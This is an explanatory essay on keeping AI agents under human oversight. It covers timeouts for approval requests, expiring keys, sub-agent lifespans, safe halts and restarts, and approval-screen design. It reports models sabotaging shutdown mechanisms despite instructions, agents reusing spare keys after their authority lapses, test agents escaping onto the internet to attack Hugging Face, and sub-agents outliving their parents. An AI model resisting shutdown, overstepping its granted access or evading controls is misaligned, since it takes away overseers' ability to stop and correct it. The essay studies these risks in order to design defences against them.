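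A system *fails closed* if it blocks the action when the reviewer doesn't answer, and *fails open* if it lets the action go ahead. Passing the request to someone else only postpones this choice, since they may not answer either.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, quotes a fail-closed rule from the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. Crews placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn following trains. A driver who set one off had to stop and then continue cautiously, and the absence of any further signal "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal".

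Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends much the same for agents. Under its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a request that times out should go to a second reviewer or to management, or end in a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". Actions that only read data need no approval. AWS also warns that without a time limit, an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewers are away. Waiting can cause technical problems too. On one AWS service, an agent that stops answering status checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes.

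HiveMQ, which sells software for connecting industrial equipment, lets customers choose what happens when no one answers an agent's approval request. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes three options: *continue* carries out the action as if a person had approved it, *skip* passes over it for now, and *reject* cancels it. By default, the agent waits five minutes and continues. An agent that asks for one approval at a time could therefore carry out 96 unapproved actions in an eight-hour night.

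HiveMQ advises customers to choose *reject* for high-impact actions such as deleting records. It's worth setting this explicitly and testing it by leaving a request unanswered, because the general fallback is *continue*. For hours when nobody is at work, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests a short wait followed by *continue* for actions where an unapproved run is tolerable. That may be reasonable for a small sensor adjustment, but it is the reverse of a stop rule because it gives the agent more freedom when nobody is there.

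Rejecting a request is not always the safe choice. In HiveMQ's example, an agent finds that a factory's products are failing quality checks and asks to stop the production line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running.

Suppose that stopping the line needlessly costs $5,000, and that letting it run with a real fault costs $50,000 in spoiled goods. If the agent asks to stop the line and is right with probability q, refusing costs $50,000 × q on average and stopping costs $5,000 × (1 − q). Stopping is cheaper whenever q is above 5,000 ÷ 55,000, or about 9%. A firm should therefore choose the default that does less harm if nobody is watching, which for an emergency stop will often be to let it happen.

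When a request is rejected because it timed out, the log should show that nobody answered. HiveMQ considers the recorded refusal useful where regulations require a recorded human decision, but no human made that decision. Unanswered requests are also some of the best evidence that review has lapsed.

### Authority that expires

Failing closed only affects actions that an agent has to ask about. Many agents have standing permission to edit files or run commands, so they can do these things without waiting for a reviewer. Expiring authority deals with this by making the permission run out.

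The idea has a long history in computing. A computer that keeps its own copy of a file from a shared server can read the file quickly, but the copy becomes outdated if someone else changes the original. The server could guarantee that it will get permission from every computer with a copy before allowing a change. If one of those computers crashed, though, the server might wait forever for its reply. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a time limit on the guarantee.

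During the lease, a change to the file needs the holder's permission. A holder that still needs its copy renews the lease. If the holder crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out before allowing the change, so shorter leases reduce the wait. Renewing very short leases creates extra traffic, but *Leases* reports that terms of around 10 seconds are efficient.

An agent's permissions can work in a similar way:

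1. A reviewer approves the agent's access for 30 minutes, and a separate service issues a digital key with that expiry time.
2. The agent presents the key with every request to the database or code repository.
3. The database checks the expiry time against its own clock and refuses any request that comes too late.
4. Before the key expires, the system asks the reviewer to renew it, ideally by deciding on the oldest unread change.
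5. If the reviewer does so, the service issues a new key. If not, the agent's next request fails.

The agent stops without anyone having to notice the reviewer's silence or send a command. This is the main advantage over a timer that sends a stop command, because the agent would keep running if the timer program crashed or the network lost the message. The drawback is that a fault in the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it.

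A firm can choose the key's lifetime the way it would choose a timer, because if a reviewer disappears right after renewing the key, the agent keeps its access for the full period.

AWS applies a version of this to standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent stops asking. It recommends that each approval be revocable and cover only a specific command or resource. Riskier actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or require a person to reconfirm it at regular intervals. The "don't ask again" button that many Claude Code users clicked is both convenient and risky because one approval can cover months of later actions.

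### Enforcing the expiry

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not a computer that breaks the rules, for instance by still using its copy after the lease has ended. Designers of agents have to allow for that case.

Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 AI models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over anything the user types. These were artificial situations, and nobody knows how often agents resist in ordinary use. An agent may also keep working after its authority ends without deliberately resisting, for example by treating a refused request as a technical fault and trying another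 key it finds in a file.

The services that an agent acts on should therefore enforce the expiry. As Perez explains, a model can only produce a request, and conventional software has to carry it out. Revoking a key or closing an account stops the action whatever the model produces next. This works only if the agent cannot issue its own keys, use the reviewer's account or change the clock that the service relies on, and has no spare keys. The last condition is easy to overlook with a coding agent on a developer's laptop, because the agent can often use the developer's own logins, which do not expire when its key does.

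An incident in July 2026 shows that a service can stop agents without help from them or their operator. During an internal OpenAI test, agents broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test four days later.

Other researchers have proposed building the same principle into AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Perez notes that the safeguard would be only as good as the decision to renew and the evidence behind it. The same is true of a reviewer's renewals. If a script renews the key, or a reviewer renews it without reading anything, the agent has permanent authority in practice.

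### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of its task. A sub-agent that runs as a separate program with its own keys may keep working after the parent agent is halted, with nothing to collect its results and perhaps nobody aware that it exists.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, proposes time-limited lifespans for sub-agents. These limits achieve little if each new sub-agent starts with a full allowance. Suppose every agent may run for 30 minutes. A parent that starts a sub-agent 29 minutes in extends the work to 59 minutes, and that sub-agent can do the same, so the chain could continue all weekend without any agent exceeding its limit.

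The simplest remedy is to prevent any sub-agent's authority from outlasting its parent's. Every agent in the chain then loses access within the original 30 minutes. The service that issues keys has to enforce this rule, since a parent that sets its sub-agents' expiry times could set them too late. The service should also refuse to give a sub-agent any permission its parent lacks, or a restricted agent could get around the restriction by delegating.

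A firm can do all this only for agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared systems, in which no single organisation can control the whole. If a firm's agent has handed a job to a supplier's agent, the firm's stop rule can cut off its own agent, but the supplier's agent may continue the job.

### Restricting an agent instead of halting it

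A reviewer's silence is not evidence that the agent is doing anything wrong. If the agent has useful work that can safely wait for review, removing some of its permissions may be less disruptive than stopping it.

| Restriction | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Prepare changes that take effect after review | Unread work keeps piling up |
| Read-only access | Search files and analyse data | The agent may leak what it reads if it can also reach outside systems |
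| Reversible actions only | Make changes that someone can undo | Other people may act on a change before anyone undoes it |
| Lower rate | Everything it could do before, more slowly | A single action can do as much damage as ever |

A drafts-only mode is a natural choice for coding agents, since a pull request changes nothing until someone merges it. The mode also needs a cap on the backlog, or the reviewer will return to hundreds of drafts. A firm could switch the agent to this mode when the reviewer misses a deadline and halt the agent when the backlog reaches the cap.

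Restricting an agent to reversible actions requires knowing which actions are reversible. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the system might act on the result first. A command to a production line fails this test, as does an email to a customer once the customer can read it.

Some irreversible actions become reversible if the system delays their effect. Perez suggests that the law should require such delays for certain actions, for example by holding a money transfer before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable for a time. The delay must be longer than the reviewer's absence. If deleted files remain recoverable for seven days and the reviewer is away for two weeks, files deleted on the first day are permanently lost a week before the reviewer returns.

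A lower rate is the weakest of these restrictions. An agent that makes 40 changes an hour would make 2,400 in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. Cutting the rate to 10 an hour reduces that to 600, still far more than anyone will read on Monday. Slowing an agent down makes sense only when the reviewer is still working and has fallen a little behind.

Restrictions are also suitable only when the agent is working properly. If it has attacked someone in a blog post or started deleting the wrong files, it should lose all its access at once, even if the reviewer is at the keyboard. As with expiry, the services have to enforce the restriction, for example by accepting only read requests from the agent's key, rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction to make no changes.

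### When halting does damage

Suppose an agent moves $100 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If the agent loses access between these steps, the money is missing from both accounts. A database can prevent this by treating the two steps as one *transaction*, which either completes or leaves everything as it was. But an agent that takes a customer's payment in one company's system and books a delivery in another's usually has no such protection. If it stops after taking the payment, someone has to book the delivery or refund the customer.

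Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment in a chemical plant can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set order, using trained operators and automatic equipment that brings the process to a defined safe state. In a common design, losing power or a control signal also drives the process toward that state. An international standard for machinery similarly distinguishes cutting the power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off.

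When a key expires, the agent loses access even if it is in the middle of a job. One way to reduce these interruptions is to let the agent start a job only if it can finish before its key expires. If moving a database takes 12 minutes and the key has 10 minutes left, the job has to wait until the key is renewed. The time estimate should include a margin, since such jobs often overrun.

A firm can also prepare a separate program to finish or undo half-finished work after a halt. This is safer than giving the agent extra time to clean up, because the agent may have caused the problem. If only the agent can finish the job, the firm could give it a key that covers only those steps and has a strict time limit.

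Modern trains use a similar compromise when a passenger pulls the alarm. If the train is at a platform, the alarm applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely. This can frighten passengers who don't know whether anyone has heard them. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, about 13 people climbed out onto the track after smoke filled a carriage and the alarm seemed to have no effect. A system that lets an agent finish a step before it halts should tell the person who pressed stop what is happening, because otherwise they may cut the power.

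A stopped system also has to stay safe with nobody tending it. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes. That night a locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down in line with railway instructions, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and explosions killed 47 people.

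Agents can leave similar hazards, though usually smaller ones. An agent may have paused backups or switched off a security check while it worked, meaning to restore them afterwards. If someone halts it first, they stay off, and the risk grows the longer they do. The agent may also have scheduled jobs or queued messages that will go ahead without it. An agent is therefore in a *safe state* only when its program is off and someone could leave everything as it is for a month without further harm.

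### Restarting the agent

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Perez describes, is a useful model of a careful restart because the aircraft's return depended on fixing the problem. US regulators grounded it in March 2019 after two fatal crashes and set no date for lifting the ban. They lifted it in November 2020, once they had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

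When an agent has halted because its reviewer stopped responding, the problem to fix is the missing review. The reviewer's return alone doesn't fix it, because the work is still unread. If the halt came from an expired key, people may be tempted to treat it as a technical nuisance and issue a new key without reviewing the work.

Before work restarts, someone should find out which jobs stopped halfway, what is still scheduled to run, and what other people have changed in the meantime. An agent that resumes with a three-day-old plan may overwrite a colleague's work. Requests held during the halt also need fresh approval, because deleting an old server may have been sensible on Friday but not after a customer's data moved onto it on Saturday.

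The reviewer then has to reduce the backlog. In the earlier example, where the agent stops at 50 unread items and restarts at 10, this means dealing with 40 items, which takes 1.6 days to do properly. If a button approves all 50 at once, the reviewer can restart the agent in a second. In one respect this is worse than having no stop rule, because the unread work now carries a record of human approval. The reviewer also learns that one click clears a halt.

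A system can leave out an "approve all" button, but a reviewer determined to approve everything will click "approve" 40 times. The system can also track how fast the reviewer works. If someone who properly checks 25 items in an eight-hour day clears 40 in an hour, they are working about 13 times as fast as usual, and the agent should stay halted until a colleague has looked at some of those approvals.

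Rejecting the whole backlog is much safer than approving it if none of the changes have taken effect. The firm loses the agent's work, which may be easy to redo, and the reviewer starts again with an empty queue. Rejecting everything is often sensible after a long absence, when many of the changes are out of date. If the changes are already live, undoing them all may cause new faults, so somebody has to read them.

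Checking a sample is a tempting middle course. Suppose 4 of the 40 items contain a serious fault and the reviewer reads 10 at random. The chance of picking none of the faulty ones is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

About three times in ten, the reviewer would see a clean sample and release all four faults. Sampling can reveal a bad batch, but because it can't show that every item is good, it suits spelling corrections better than changes to a payment system.

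If silence was the only reason for the halt, the usual reviewer can restart the agent after doing this work. If the reviewer had been approving changes without reading them, or the agent had done damage, someone else should decide whether to restart it. The agent should never be able to restart itself, and the system has to verify who is giving a restart command as carefully as it does for a stop command. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

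The agent can also regain its permissions in stages, starting with permission to write drafts. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order, so Anthropic trained a filter to block that method before gradually restoring access. That dispute involved a whole product, but a gradual return also makes sense for a single agent because a problem that survives the restart will do less harm while the agent's permissions are narrow.

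### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

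In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, courts, regulators and infrastructure providers.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. This figure overstates their reliability because most incidents involved no stop, so even careless coders who usually answered "no stop" would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. Perez settled disagreements by personal judgement and by rules fixed in advance, which generally favoured finding that a stop had occurred. Perez also rechecked 24 cases chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, and changed the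 answer in five.

The 80% figure therefore seems a fair description of the database, but it does not show how often stops fail in general. Stops that prevent harm may never make the news, so the database probably contains too few of them. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents in Perez's sense, which includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. Something stopped the system in 32% of those 120 incidents, compared with 18% of incidents involving non-agentic systems.

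In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. These cases most resemble a reviewer failing to press a stop button, although the available stop was sometimes a legal power. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Perez concludes that 506 of them lacked legal authority rather than technology, but that result depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Of the 632, 35 involved agents, and technology was missing in 30 of those. This supports building the means to stop an agent before arguing about who may use it, though few of the cases concerned software agents.

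### What the law requires

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of the seven cover stopping an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and Vietnamese authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

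Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions but excludes most coding agents. Paragraph 4(e), in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to enable a system's overseers to intervene or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define.

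These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

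Paragraph 4(e) of Article 14 covers a person's decision to stop the system, but does not require the system to stop when that person stops responding. A provider could comply with that paragraph by supplying a working stop button, even if the system then ran all weekend unattended. Other parts of the article give some support to a stricter reading. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could argue that a fast, highly autonomous system needs a dead man's switch to meet those requirements. The article permits such a device but does not mention one. Paragraph 4(b) addresses inattention, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

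Article 14 does block an action in one case if a reviewer fails to respond. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on camera, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

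## Making reviewers think before they approve

Reviewers can give the response a stop rule requires without thinking about it. A *cognitive forcing function* is a required step that is hard to complete without thinking about the decision, such as writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

The idea comes from emergency medicine, where doctors make many quick diagnoses from experience. Most are right, but a doctor who has seen flu all week may miss the one patient with meningitis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a cognitive forcing strategy as deliberately reasoning through a problem analytically where intuition may mislead. Teaching people to do this has had mixed results. Mental health professionals who learned about thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases of bipolar disorder in children, but training in forcing strategies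 did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

Training only works if people remember to doubt themselves at the right moment. A forcing function puts the doubt into the procedure, for instance with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Designers can adapt it to AI in several ways:

| Form | What a code reviewer might do | Why it might help |
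|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Write down which files a fix should change before opening the agent's version | The agent's answer cannot become the starting point |
| Wait | Study the bug report for 30 seconds before the agent's fix appears | There is time to form an idea of the right fix |
| Ask | Click to see the agent's recommendation | People may take more interest in advice they have requested |
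| Argue against | Name something that could make the fix wrong | Attention goes to the weak points |

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three forms. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals, because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

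Each participant saw one or two of six conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. One condition had no AI. Two showed the AI's advice immediately with an explanation, and one of these also noted when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing conditions, people decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it. The table groups the two immediate-advice conditions together and the three forcing conditions together.

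| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | n/a | 30% | 26% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient, but people with no AI still did much better. The small drop in the last row could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs.

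Across all meals, forcing functions made almost no difference: people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since people did better with forcing functions when the AI was wrong, the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right. Their accuracy on those meals would have fallen from about 72% to 67%, presumably because some people second-guessed good advice and rejected it.

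Needless rejections matter more when an agent is nearly always right. Suppose one change in 100 is faulty, and a forcing function raises the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch by 19 percentage points but also raises the share of good changes they reject by 5 points. In 10,000 changes, reviewers would catch 19 more faults and reject 495 more good changes. The forcing function is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 26 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is plausible for a change to a payment system but not for a spelling correction.

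People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A firm that chooses its approval screen by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the one that works worst.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that people who enjoy it more benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of that group who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11%. In the other group it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other does not establish that the groups differ. For the first choice alone, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points. The group that enjoyed thinking also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate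 advice, while the other group showed no such preference.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Reviewers of an agent's work often have to judge a plan with several steps, which is harder than choosing an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The 214 participants each spent about an hour on five tasks. For each task, they saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it, and rated whether these were ready to use. They then answered the questions for their condition, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step.

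The *assumptions* prompt had people pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted there. The *what-if* prompt had them pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most. People who answered it accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the what-if prompt accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't show that either prompt is better than a "Proceed" button.

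The result is harder to interpret because of a further analysis in the appendix, where Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between participants. Estimated accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, the reverse of the order in the raw data. They nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent.

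One possible explanation is a swapped label, which would mean the model actually estimates how often people were wrong. In the model, people also did better on the flawed plans, but in the raw data they did worse, and a swapped label would explain both reversals. If so, its estimates favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt, but if the labels are correct, the prompt may have done harm.

Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the groups, though people found answering the assumptions prompt alone less demanding than answering both prompts. They rated the pair as more helpful than either prompt alone, but the pair did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts led some participants to return to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One participant said the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process".

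### When people keep the wrong answer anyway

An earlier experiment, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), gives less reason for optimism. Thirty-four employees of a large company answered questions about its personnel policies, using a policy document and an AI's suggested reply. Half the suggestions were false. Depending on their group, participants wrote their own reply first, read the document first, or saw the relevant passages highlighted. Each person did four tasks with this help and four without it.

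False suggestions lowered the quality of the replies, and the forcing functions did not significantly reduce this effect. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also overrelied on the AI less than in the meal experiment, so the forcing functions had less to correct. They used some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks where its suggestion was right and 13% where it was false.

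Some of the mistakes were new, however. When asked about using a company credit card to book a hotel for a personal trip, one participant copied the AI's reply that this was fine, then added the correct rule, which was to use a personal card. Another gave a sound first answer, that they did not have the information, but adopted most of the AI's false answer after seeing it.

A code reviewer could note a real concern in a comment and then approve the change anyway. An approval screen can help prevent this by locking the "approve" button until that concern is resolved.

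### What worked in hospitals

Hospitals have tested forcing functions on professionals during their ordinary work. Doctors ordering drugs and tests by computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to one of three screens and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions.

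One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw a screen with the patient's name, gender and age and confirmed them with a single click, while a third saw a screen that blocked the order until they typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

The researchers counted how often someone placed an order, quickly cancelled it and placed it again for a different patient. They checked 223 of these events and found that 170 were real mix-ups. The click reduced the odds of such an event by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing added about 6.6 seconds to each session.

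These results are the best evidence that requiring people to produce an answer works better than requiring them to click a button, and that a button still has some effect. But the doctors already knew which patient they meant to treat and only had to notice that the wrong record was open. A reviewer who has misunderstood what a command does cannot correct that mistake just by paying attention to the command's name.

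Better displays may prevent many slips without taking any time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* that the odds of a mix-up at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included the patient's photograph. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers about 2.6 million orders, also reports fewer mix-ups with photographs. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. Even so, a firm could label every request that touches a live system with a large coloured banner, since this adds no work for the reviewer.

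### One request, two approval screens

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up a test database. The agent requests permission to delete every customer account inactive for two years. Because of a wrong setting, its command would run on the live database.

The first version of the approval screen shows the command above two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". The developer will catch the mistake only if they notice the database's name in the command, and they may well click "Approve" because they asked for old test accounts to be deleted.

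The second version shows the same command but keeps "Approve" locked until the developer answers two questions:

1. Which system will this change?
2. How many accounts will it delete?

Before the screen appears, separate software identifies the database and counts the matching accounts without deleting them. The developer answers "test database" and "about 200". The correct answers are the live database and 48,000, so the button stays locked and the screen shows both sets of answers side by side.

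The correct answers must come from the database, not from the agent's description. If that description is wrong about where the agent is working, a developer who copies it will also give the wrong answer, and the mismatch will reveal the problem. The check on the second answer should be loose, because someone who expects 200 deletions when the actual number is 230 has understood the command. After a large mismatch, a colleague should handle the request, because the correct answers are now on the screen and the developer could copy them.

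These questions have right answers, unlike the prompts in the writing experiment, so a wrong answer can block the action. Open prompts can only encourage reviewers to think. But a reviewer can answer every question correctly and still be wrong about something the questions don't cover. A developer who knows that the command will delete 48,000 live accounts, but wrongly believes nobody needs them, will pass. Some outcomes are also hard to predict or check in advance, such as how a customer will react to an email.

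Suppose the plain button takes 3 seconds and the two questions take 30, not counting the time to read the command. Over 100 approvals a day, the cost would be:

| Screen | Time per day |
|---|---|
| Plain button for all 100 | 5 minutes |
| Two questions for all 100 | 50 minutes |
| Two questions for the 5 riskiest, plain button for the rest | about 7 minutes |

Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how many more dangerous requests the questions help the reviewer catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, so one arrives every ten working days, and the questions raise the reviewer's chance of catching it by 20 percentage points. The firm catches one more dangerous request every 50 days. If the questions appear on all 100 daily requests, answering them takes 37.5 hours over those 50 days, which costs $2,250 at $60 an hour. If they appear only on the five riskiest requests each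 day, and the dangerous request is always among them, answering them takes less than two hours and costs about $110.

The second arrangement depends on choosing the right five. Buçinca and colleagues and Ashktorab and colleagues both suggest using forcing functions selectively, guided partly by how uncertain the AI is. For agents, selecting by uncertainty would miss confident mistakes like the one in the example. Choosing by the action itself is safer, for instance by requiring answers for any action that deletes data from a live system.

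### Waiting periods

A minimum viewing time, which keeps the approve button grey for a set period, is the easiest forcing function to add and also the easiest to defeat, since a reviewer can read the news until the button becomes active. With a 30-second wait, 100 approvals a day would take up 50 minutes. That is as much time as the two questions take, but the firm would learn nothing about what the reviewer understood.

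In the waiting condition of the meal experiment, participants could see the meal but not the AI's advice for 30 seconds, so they had a chance to form their own view. Most approval screens would show the agent's proposal from the start, so the experiment does not justify greying out the approve button for a while. That delay would only give people more time with an answer they already have. A screen that copied the experiment would show the problem first and the agent's solution later.

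Five emergency departments in New York City have used a much shorter pause. Their ordering system made doctors wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. Doctors tended to take longer than the minimum, which suggests they were not just waiting for the delay to end. But the system combined the pause with the confirmation, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the pause.

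### Written reasons

A firm can also require reviewers to write why they are approving a change. Reviewers who do this many times a day will soon settle on a stock phrase, such as "Checked, looks fine", and a minimum length would only lead them to use a longer one.

Software can flag a reviewer who pastes in the same sentence 40 times. But the reviewer can give each change to a chatbot and get a fluent, specific and different reason within seconds. The firm's record would then look like careful review, and might even be accurate, though no person had considered the changes. This is worse than a record of "looks fine", which doesn't mislead later readers.

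A chatbot can also answer questions about the affected system and the expected result. If it does so reliably, the firm may as well run it openly as an automatic check. A colleague could test what the reviewer understands by picking one of the week's approvals at random and asking the reviewer to explain it in conversation, with the change on the screen but no AI tool. Ten minutes a week is less work than writing 100 reasons a day, and a reviewer who expects the conversation has some reason to read the changes. No experiment described here has tested this, and a friendly colleague may be too polite to question a weak explanation.

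Written reasons are more useful when they are rare. A reviewer who approves one major change a week can be expected to write three honest sentences about it, and if the change fails, those sentences will help others learn what the reviewer believed at the time.

Firms could also use AI to write the questions. In the experiment on plans, a language model wrote the assumptions that people could choose from, along with a wrong option for each step. This makes it practical to ask something new each time, so reviewers can't memorise the answers. But if the same model also wrote the plan, it may miss a problem in the plan and then write no question about it.

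### Minutes in the laboratory, months at work

The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the policy experiment about 30 and the writing experiment an hour. In about two hours, a reviewer with 100 approvals a day would make as many decisions as a participant made in the whole meal experiment. All three experiments were too short to show whether people still think about the questions in the third month.

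Participants also saw far more AI errors than most reviewers do. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, half of the policy questions and three of the five plans, so participants had good reason to doubt it. A reviewer whose agent makes one dangerous request in 1,000 would answer the questions correctly for weeks without learning anything from them, and could easily start answering by habit.

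Medicine has the same gap in its evidence. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. The trial of the ordering screens is an exception, since it ran for about seven months of real work. The Hospitalist reports that wrong-patient orders in the New York emergency departments were 30% below their original rate soon after the pause was introduced and still 25% below it two years later.

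That is encouraging, because it means a forcing function can keep most of its effect on busy professionals who see it every day. However, the study compared different periods, so other changes over the two years may have contributed, and it counted only errors that someone noticed and corrected. The slip it examined also takes only a moment to recognise, whereas judging an agent's plan takes much longer, which gives reviewers more reason to look for a shortcut.

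A firm can compare the two approval screens by randomly assigning reviewers to one or the other and planting errors for them to catch. If reviewers catch 14% with the plain button and 34% with the questions, the firm needs about 70 planted errors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should repeat the comparison after six months, because reviewers who think about the questions in the first week may by then answer them automatically.

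## The cost of stopping, and AI reviewers as a substitute

Stops and approval screens take up the reviewer's time, and most also make the agent wait. The main objection to frequent stops is that people fed up with them will switch them off and end up with less protection than a milder safeguard would have given.

Waiting for a review often takes longer than the review itself. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process take ten times as long. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours once a colleague has to review it. If an agent writes the fix in three minutes, it saves 27 minutes, but the wait for review is just as long. The factor of ten comes from experience, not measurement. Permission prompts cause the same kind of delay. An agent may sit idle for an hour because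 nobody saw a prompt that takes three seconds to answer.

### How users avoided the prompts

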